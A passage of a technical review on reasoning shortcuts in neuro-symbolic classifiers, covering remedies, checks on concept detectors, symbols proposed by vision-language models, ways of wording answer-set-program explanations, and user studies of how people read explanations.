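| sums, with the extra examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Swapping 4 and 5, or 3 and 2, changes neither their sum nor their product, so sums and products together leave four possible assignments until something fixes the order. Marconato and colleagues, however, state that only the correct reading remains.

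The same fault is more serious in traffic. A system that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops correctly, because the rule requires stopping for either, but its explanation includes a light that isn't there. Marconato and colleagues then add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. In an emergency, the system would detect a red light and no pedestrian, and drive towards the person.

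*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* measured how often shortcuts occur with three ways of combining networks and rules. DeepProbLog sums probabilities as in the formula above, Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, and the Semantic Loss penalises a network during training for breaking the rules. In one test, where the training images covered every pair of digits, the researchers trained each method until they had 30 models that predicted the sums almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of each method's models had learned a shortcut, but none had when the network processed each digit separately.

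Separate processing was not enough in a harder test that used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. With these pairs, a network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get the sums right, much as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. With the Semantic Loss, the system got almost every sum right (F1 score 99.3) but hardly any of the digits (0.2).

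### What reduces shortcuts

The researchers tried three remedies on the 16 pairs. They gave the network the true values of some features, rewarded it for using all ten digit names about equally often (an *entropy* term), and had a second network redraw the image from the features (*reconstruction*). Each cell below gives the F1 score for the sums, then the digits.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
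|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| + some feature labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| + entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| + reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| + feature labels and entropy | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| + all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

No single remedy solved the problem for any method. Combining feature labels with entropy worked well for two of the three methods. The Semantic Loss improved least, probably because its class prediction comes from a separate network layer, which can get the sum right even when the digit readings are wrong.

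Training on a second task with the same features also helped. In an experiment on sums and products, models trained only on sums had a digit score of 0, and those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78. Training on both tasks together raised the score to at least 98 for all three methods.

The remedies worked less well on the driving scenes. DeepProbLog trained on actions alone scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for features. Adding feature labels raised the feature score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained only to detect the features scored 60.3, so most of the remaining errors probably come from features that are hard to detect in these images. Repairing the rules would not fix those errors.

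*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that class labels alone cannot, in general, identify the correct features. Researchers have therefore since looked for shortcuts before training and for labels that are easier to collect. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use an answer set program to list every assignment of names to features that satisfies the rules. If each name belongs to exactly one feature and the program finds only the intended assignment, the rules fix the meaning of every feature.

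In an example from Takemura and colleagues, four outputs must receive the names 0, 1, 2 and 3. The outputs for 0 and 3 have to add up to 3, and so do the outputs for 1 and 2. Eight assignments satisfy this. The paper says that fixing the output for 1 leaves four, but it leaves two, because the output for 2 then has only one possible name and only 0 and 3 can still swap. For larger problems the check can be slow, since deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete (no known method is fast in every case).

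*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per feature value as an anchor. Digits need ten labelled images, and only the assignment that matches all ten is correct. Marconato and colleagues explain that such anchors can work as well as labelling every feature if images of the same feature lie close together in the network's internal representation. This condition is plausible for digits but harder to meet for pedestrians in street scenes.

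When labels are unavailable, a developer can train several models and compare their features. A 2024 method called *bears* trains five to ten feature extractors to solve the task in different ways. If the extractors agree on green lights but disagree on pedestrians and red lights, users know which features to distrust. The comparison does not correct the features, and agreement does not prove that they are right.

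### Four checks on a finished system

Developers can compare the detectors' outputs with features that people have marked on a set of test images. A table of true against reported values shows which features a detector misses, merges or swaps, so this check finds most shortcuts. Plain accuracy can mislead for rare features. If 5% of towers have a displaced block, a detector that never reports one is 95% accurate. Accuracy estimates are also less precise with fewer images. If a detector is right on 180 of 200, its true accuracy may be from about 85% to 93%.

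A good score shows that the name fits images like those in the test, but it does not show what the detector responds to or whether its exact values carry extra information about the class.

In a logic program, the developer can replace `none_displaced` with `displaced` and run the solver again. If the class changes, the rules use that feature. This check doesn't use the image, so it can't show that the feature's name matches what the model detects.

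Correcting wrong features can still reveal a shortcut. In the digit example, the network reads 4 and 5 as 3 and 6 and gets the correct sum of 9. When a user corrects only the 3 to a 4, the sum becomes 10. If a correct repair makes the answer worse, several features were probably wrong in ways that cancelled out. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists this loss of control among the harms of shortcuts.

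In a concept bottleneck model, a trained layer sits above the features, and leakage can make that layer respond badly to corrected values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets all features to their true values, then compares the accuracy of the model's own upper layer with that of a new layer trained on true values from the start. If the new layer reaches 85% and the model's own layer 70%, the 15-point difference is due to leakage. The paper treats a poor result as a sure sign of leakage, but warns that leakage may still be present when the result is good.

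Giving the model false feature values is also informative. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) studied models with a second, unnamed channel beside the named features. If the named features contain everything needed to predict the class, replacing their values with random ones should reduce accuracy nearly to the level of guessing. Any accuracy above that suggests the model is using the other channel. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both correct and incorrect values, but cautions that a strong response is merely consistent with the model relying on its features and does not directly measure leakage.

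**Alter the named part in the image and run the whole system again.** The developer covers the bird's feet or recolours its chest, and records both the feature and the class. When the rules make the decision, the results mean the following:

| Feature | Class | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| changes | changes | The explanation passes this test |
| changes | stays | Another rule also gives the class, or the class does not need this feature |
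| stays | stays | The detector responds to something else, or the change was too small |
| stays | changes | The edit also affected another feature |

With a surrogate, the last row can also mean that the network used the altered part even though the surrogate has no feature for it.

A detector may pass this check because it reacts to the grey patch over the feet, which is itself unusual, and not to the missing feet. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the picture helps separate the two effects. The check also edits only one part of the picture, so it does not show how the detector behaves when the background changes.

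**A detector can be tested on images that show the feature without its usual context, or the context without the feature.** Suppose a detector for webbed feet is right on 980 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, all of ducks on water and hens on grass. The developer then collects 100 photographs of ducks on grass and 100 of hens beside water. The detector reports webbed feet for 20 of these ducks and 85 of these hens, so it is right on only 35 of the 200 images, or 17.5%. This shows that the detector responds mostly to the water. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* includes a similar test that masks the background.

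If the detector had passed, this context would no longer be a likely explanation for its success. Other contexts, such as the season, the camera or the distance to the bird, could still explain it, and someone has to think of each one before testing it.

### Symbols proposed by vision-language models

Language models can propose features for a class without hand labelling, but some of these features may not be visible in an image. When asked for signs of a basophil, a type of white blood cell, one model suggested "presence of allergic response". Basophils take part in allergic reactions, but an image of a single cell does not show one.

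In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to base the proposed symbols on the training images. A vision-language model first lists what is visible in a sample of these images. A language model then uses the lists to propose symbols, combines up to three of them into a rule, and discards rules it rates as implausible.

For a new image, a vision-language model estimates the probability that each symbol is present. A rule's score is the lowest probability among its symbols, and a class gets the score of its best rule. The system then mixes this with the score that a vision-language model gives the class directly:

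final score = (1 − λ) · direct score + λ · rule score

In one example, the direct scores are 0.48 for basophil and 0.52 for eosinophil, another white blood cell, and the best basophil rule scores 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the setting for blood cells, basophil has a combined score of 0.715. Eosinophil would score higher only if its rule score were above 0.91.

The rules therefore explain only part of the decision. Suppose class A has a rule score of 0.60 and a direct score of 0.30, while class B has 0.55 and 0.70. With equal weights, B wins by 0.625 to 0.45, although A has the higher rule score. An explanation that gives only B's rule would omit the direct score, which decided the case.

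Sinha and colleagues compared three systems on five image collections: a vision-language model alone, the same model with rules from Symbol-LLM, and Concept-RuleNet. Symbol-LLM proposes symbols using only the class names. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with InstructBLIP as the vision-language model.

| Images | Model alone | Symbol-LLM | Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11.6 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
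| Skin conditions | 5.1 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Land use (UC Merced) | 41.3 | 48.0 | 57.3 |
| Land use (WHU) | 14.3 | 14.3 | 20.4 |
| Animals and plants | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.2 |

Concept-RuleNet scores about five points higher than Symbol-LLM on average. On the UC Merced images, the researchers added the visual lists one stage at a time. The largest gain, from 49.5% to 55.1%, came when the language model used the lists to search for new symbols. But the blood cell images have eight classes, so random guessing would already be right 12.5% of the time. The vision-language models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

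The evidence that the symbols match the images is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Concept-RuleNet's abstract reports up to 50% fewer hallucinated symbols, but the paper has no table of these counts. Its main test uses InstructBLIP to estimate how likely each symbol is to appear in the images. Concept-RuleNet's symbols score higher than Symbol-LLM's, which average below 0.5 on both land-use collections. But InstructBLIP also checks the symbols in the accuracy comparison above, so any systematic error it makes would affect both results. Human labels for a few hundred images would be a better standard.

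The published examples show why this check is needed. For lymphocytes in the blood-cell collection, the lists of visible features mention the dermis, a layer of skin that does not appear in pictures of single blood cells. The prompt may encourage this, because it gives the vision-language model the class before requesting the visible features. Two of the printed rules include the symbols "lymphocyte morphology" and "lymphocyte characteristics are observed", which name the class itself, so an explanation based on them would be circular.

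In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) name the symbols only after learning the rules. Their system, γILP, groups similar objects from unlabelled images and learns rules with placeholders for the relations between them. A multimodal language model then describes each relation in words, based on the objects associated with its placeholder. The classification doesn't use these names, so a wrong name would make the explanation wrong without changing the accuracy.

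## Wording explanations and testing them on people

Once a justification tool or a tree has supplied the reasons for a label, software still has to put them into words. Take a small rule for yield signs and the facts that the detectors reported for a picture `s1`:

```
sign(S,yield) ← shape(S,inverted_triangle), border(S,red), not crossed(S)

shape(s1,inverted_triangle)
border(s1,red)
colour(s1,white)
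```

The program labels `s1` a yield sign because of its shape, its border, and the lack of evidence that a cross runs over it. The rule does not use the white colour.

### Four ways to word one derivation

A *fixed template* is a sentence with gaps for the class and the conditions. A template filled from this derivation could read "This is a yield sign because it is an inverted triangle, it has a red border, and nothing shows that it is crossed out". The same derivation always gives the same text, and a designer has to check each template only once. However, the sentences are stiff, and someone has to write a template for every kind of literal.

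Software can fill even a good template with the wrong content. If it draws on the answer set, as Riley and Sridharan's system does, rather than the derivation, the sentence could wrongly include the white colour as a reason.

xclingo lets the designer attach *messages* to rules and atoms. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, introduced the notation, in which a percent sign inside the quotation marks is a gap and `:-` stands for the arrow:

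```
%!trace_rule {"% is a yield sign",S}
sign(S,yield) :- shape(S,inverted_triangle), border(S,red), not crossed(S).

%!trace {"% is an inverted triangle",S} shape(S,inverted_triangle).
%!trace {"% has a red border",S} border(S,red).
```

For `s1`, the output would be:

```
|__"s1 is a yield sign"
|  |__"s1 is an inverted triangle"
|  |__"s1 has a red border"
```

An ordinary solver treats the messages as comments, so they cannot change the label. Designers can keep the messages for atoms in a separate file, with a version for each language or group of users. The method also works for decision trees. *Explainable Machine Larning for liver transplantation* (2021) converts one into an annotated program, in which the message "% is %" puts a feature and its value into words.

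The output does not mention the absence of a cross, because xclingo never prints conditions with `not`. It also skips every step that has no message. If the designer forgot the message for the border, the user would read that `s1` is a yield sign because it is an inverted triangle. An automatic mode avoids such gaps by labelling every rule with its head, but its output is longer and more technical.

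s(CASP) has *automatic phrases* for every literal, so the designer doesn't have to write anything. In the format that Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe, the derivation becomes:

```
'sign' holds (for s1, and yield), because
    'shape' holds (for s1, and inverted_triangle), and
    'border' holds (for s1, and red), and
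    there is no evidence that 'crossed' holds (for s1)
```

Strong negation is worded differently, as "it is not the case that". The same patterns can translate the program itself, with "if" in place of "because", so a traffic expert who doesn't program can read the rules in the same words as the explanations. Explanations at the two shorter levels of detail include conditions with `not` only if the user turns on an extra option.

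Arias and colleagues use a program that recommends drugs for heart failure to show why these conditions matter. xclingo's explanation for choosing an ACE inhibitor gives the stage of the disease and the diagnosis. s(CASP) adds that there is no evidence of pregnancy or a history of angioedema (a dangerous swelling). A doctor would want to check both before prescribing the drug.

Finally, a *language model* can rewrite any of these texts. For a learner driver, it might write, "This is a yield sign. You can recognise it by its white, upside-down triangle with a red border, and it isn't crossed out." This version is the most readable of the four, but it is also the only one with two mistakes.

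### Small changes in wording

The first mistake is citing the white colour. The sign is white, but the program would have given the same label to a yellow sign with the same shape and border. "You can recognise it by" presents the colour as a reason for the label, and "because" would do the same. If a designer wants to mention such features, a separate sentence is safer, such as "The system also detected that the sign is white."

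The second mistake is "it isn't crossed out". The program only failed to find evidence of a cross, perhaps because a branch hid part of the sign. People make this change too. s(CASP) lets designers replace its automatic phrases with their own. In a program about whether Bob goes to the opera or stays at home, Arias and colleagues replace the automatic phrase for `not home`, "there is no evidence that 'home' holds", with "Bob does not stay at home". This is harmless in a puzzle about Bob's plans, but a similar pattern for a cross detector would present a missed detection as a fact about the sign.

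An explanation taken from a decision-tree branch can leave out how uncertain the label is. If only 45 of the 50 training signs at a leaf were yield signs, "yield sign, because it is an inverted triangle with a red border" doesn't mention the other five. The explanation should also give the proportion, worded as a share of past examples rather than as "the system is 90% sure".

### Language models as translators

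Geibinger, Kaminski and Oetsch (2024) use a language model both before and after the solver in *Explanations for Guess-and-Check ASP Encodings Using an LLM (Extended Abstract)*. Their programs contain rules that propose solutions and constraints that reject bad ones. According to Eiter and colleagues' description of this preliminary work, the model parses the user's question and later translates the result, a minimal unsatisfiable set, into natural language. The Ecosyste.ms software index entry for *ExplaidLLM* (2025) describes a command-line tool that also combines such sets with a language model to help programmers debug their programs.

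Using a language model to parse the user's question adds another possible error. If the model parsed "why is this a yield sign?" as "why is this not a stop sign?", the user would get a correct answer to the wrong question. The software can help the user notice this by wording the parsed question with a template and printing it above the answer.

*A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization* (Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo, 2026) measures how well language models describe answer sets. It compares several methods on requests to a fashion shop assistant, for which reference texts were available. The simplest method gives the model the bare facts. Another adds a description of what each predicate means. A third uses a template to turn each fact into a sentence, and the model only combines the sentences.

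They then tried the second and third methods on explanations of Sudoku solutions. Seven ASP researchers compared 15 pairs of texts without knowing which method had produced each text. The table shows results for Mistral 3, which scored best of the eight models they tested. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning to the reference text, and BLEU measures overlap in wording.

| | Bare facts | Facts and descriptions | Templates first |
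|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (shop requests) | 0.918 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
| BLEU (shop requests) | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Supported by the facts (Sudoku) | – | 73% | 79% |
| Logically correct (Sudoku) | – | 82% | 92% |
| Clarity, from 1 to 5 (Sudoku) | – | 3.41 | 3.78 |
| Preferred (Sudoku) | – | 28% | 46% |

When given only bare facts, the model often left out important values. The other two methods had nearly the same automatic scores, but the experts rated the template-based texts higher on every question. Letting the model word each predicate separately did not improve on templates and took more than four times as long.

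Even with templates, the experts found only 79% of the texts supported by the facts, though they agreed less on this question than on logical correctness. The templates cannot drop a fact by themselves, so the model probably introduced at least some of the problems when it combined the sentences. Alviano and colleagues did not test templates without a language model, so the study does not show how much faithfulness the texts lose when a model makes them smoother.

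### Checking a rewritten text

A designer who wants the fluency of a language model can compare each rewritten text with its derivation:

1. List the conditions in the derivation and mark each one as true, proved false or merely without evidence. For a label from a tree, add the leaf's counts.
2. Have a person, or a second model that has not seen the derivation, list the reasons in the rewritten text with the same marks.
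3. Compare the two lists in both directions. A condition missing from the second list is lost, and one missing from the first is added.
4. If the lists differ, show the user the template's text instead.

For the learner driver's text, the comparison gives:

| Derivation | Rewritten text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| inverted triangle | upside-down triangle | same |
| red border | red border | same |
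| no evidence of a cross | not crossed out | too strong |
| – | white | added |

The solver is useful as an extra test but cannot replace the comparison. It would be given only the conditions from the text as facts, to see whether "yield" still follows. This catches a lost border, because the rule can't apply without it. But a text with the added white colour would pass, since an irrelevant fact does no harm here. A text that never mentions the cross would also pass, because `not crossed(s1)` holds unless `crossed(s1)` is stated.

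A second model can also misread the text, but a sign classifier's vocabulary is small enough that a simple word search can flag any colour, shape or symbol that the derivation does not contain.

### Applying an explanation to new cases

A text can pass this check and still be of little use to its readers. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested whether people understand xclingo's explanations better when software first simplifies the program behind them. One of their examples classifies flowers:

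```
needs_water ← water_habitat
needs_water ← mud_habitat
scent ← spiky, needs_water, large_head
```

*Clustering* merges details that lead to the same conclusion, so "water" and "mud" become "water or mud". *Removal* deletes details that make no difference within a given collection of cases. If all the flowers in the collection have spiky leaves, `spiky` disappears from the rule. The simplified program has to meet this condition for every case F in the collection:

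m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F))

P is the program, AS gives its answer sets, and m is the simplification. Simplifying the original program's answer sets must give the same result as running the simplified program on the simplified facts.

The guarantee covers only the collection. The simplified rule could predict a scent for a flower with smooth leaves, although the original program does not. Removal is therefore riskier than the method of Izza and colleagues, which drops unneeded conditions from a branch and works for every combination of feature values. A text shortened by removal should identify the collection, for example with "among these flowers".

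Participants in the online study learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from tables of attributes. For each kind, they saw two positive examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group read the full explanations, and the others read versions with clustering, removal or both. Saribatur and colleagues report 99 participants, but their group sizes (19, 19, 15 and 44) add up to 97.

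Both groups whose explanations used clustering classified the new cases significantly more accurately than the group given full explanations. The overall effect of simplification on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049). Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy.

The group with both changes also answered faster than the groups with full or clustered explanations. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the speed to removal, and the comparison with clustering alone supports this. But they report no significant gain in speed for the 15 people who had removal alone. Removal may help only when combined with clustering, or the group may have been too small to show an effect.

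The simplified explanations did not make participants significantly more confident, and all groups rated the explanations about equally useful. A survey of opinions alone would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

Participants were right on 82% of positive cases but only 70% of negative ones. This may be because they had studied explanations only for positive examples. Earlier research also suggests that negative cases are harder when a rule combines several conditions.

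This study measured how well people could predict the program's output after reading its explanations. It did not test whether they would notice a wrong label. It also did not test the wording of missing evidence, because the researchers used strong negation instead of default negation.

### Trust and noticing errors

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied four explanation methods by asking nearly 1,000 people to judge predictions about pictures. GradCAM and BagNet highlight important areas of a picture, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of it with prototypes.

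In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. A convincing explanation can therefore increase users' trust in a wrong prediction.

In the *distinction* task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues hid the class names and used bird species that most people don't know, so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They report that participants chose correctly only 40% of the time on such a task, where guessing would give 25%.

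The prototype tree needed a different version of this task. Its 511 decision nodes overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants saw the model's decisions up to the last two nodes. They then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present, which led them to one of four classes. The task measures whether a person compares pictures the way the model does. For both prototype methods, Kim and colleagues found a gap between the model's similarity scores and people's own judgements of similarity, so a reader can understand every step of a branch and still disagree with the results of its tests.

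The explanations did little to help participants find the model's errors, but participants still preferred to have them. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate before they would switch to it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies and proposes another. It objects that people rate vague qualities unreliably on a fine scale. It also points out that HIVE hid the strength of each match and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. The first objection weakens the similarity ratings but not the distinction task, where each answer is right or wrong. The second applies to both, since the hidden values might have helped participants choose. But Kim and colleagues simplified the displays after pilot studies, and the full ones might have been harder to use.

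### Results that seem to conflict

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people looked at prototypes and guessed which class each belonged to. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. The task was much easier than those in HIVE, so these figures don't necessarily contradict HIVE's poor results. The classes were ten familiar kinds of object, and anyone who recognises a dog's ear can name the class without knowing anything about the model.

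In the same study, participants rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying the class, so recognizing a prototype is weak evidence that it is useful.

*This Looks Like Those* (2023) compared ProtoPNet with ProtoConcepts, which illustrates each prototype with several patches. People scored 51.5% with ProtoPNet's explanations, which was not significantly better than guessing, and 62.1% with ProtoConcepts' explanations, a significant improvement. For example, patches showing the red chests of several different birds make it clearer that the colour matters, whereas a single patch could also stand for a shape or a texture.

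In the study by Saribatur and colleagues, removing conditions alone did not make people more accurate, but clustering them did, even though "water or mud" is longer than "water". HIVE's participants had trouble with explanations that the researchers had already shortened. Cutting conditions can save readers time, but grouping details or adding examples improved their accuracy more.

Preference is an equally poor guide. The ASP experts preferred the texts that they also judged more correct, but they could read the facts and logic behind them. HIVE's participants, who had no such access, valued explanations that often misled them. Mutahar and Miller found that people could interpret surrogate trees more easily, but this doesn't show whether those people would have noticed a tree that gave the wrong reason.

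None of these studies tested whether people who read a rule-based explanation of a picture notice when a detector has made a mistake. A simple experiment could test this using the yield sign example. Participants would see pictures of signs with labels and explanations, including some signs where the detector had missed a cross. One group would read "it is not crossed out" and the other "the system found no cross". Comparing the share of wrong labels each group catches would show whether the second, more cautious wording makes readers more careful.
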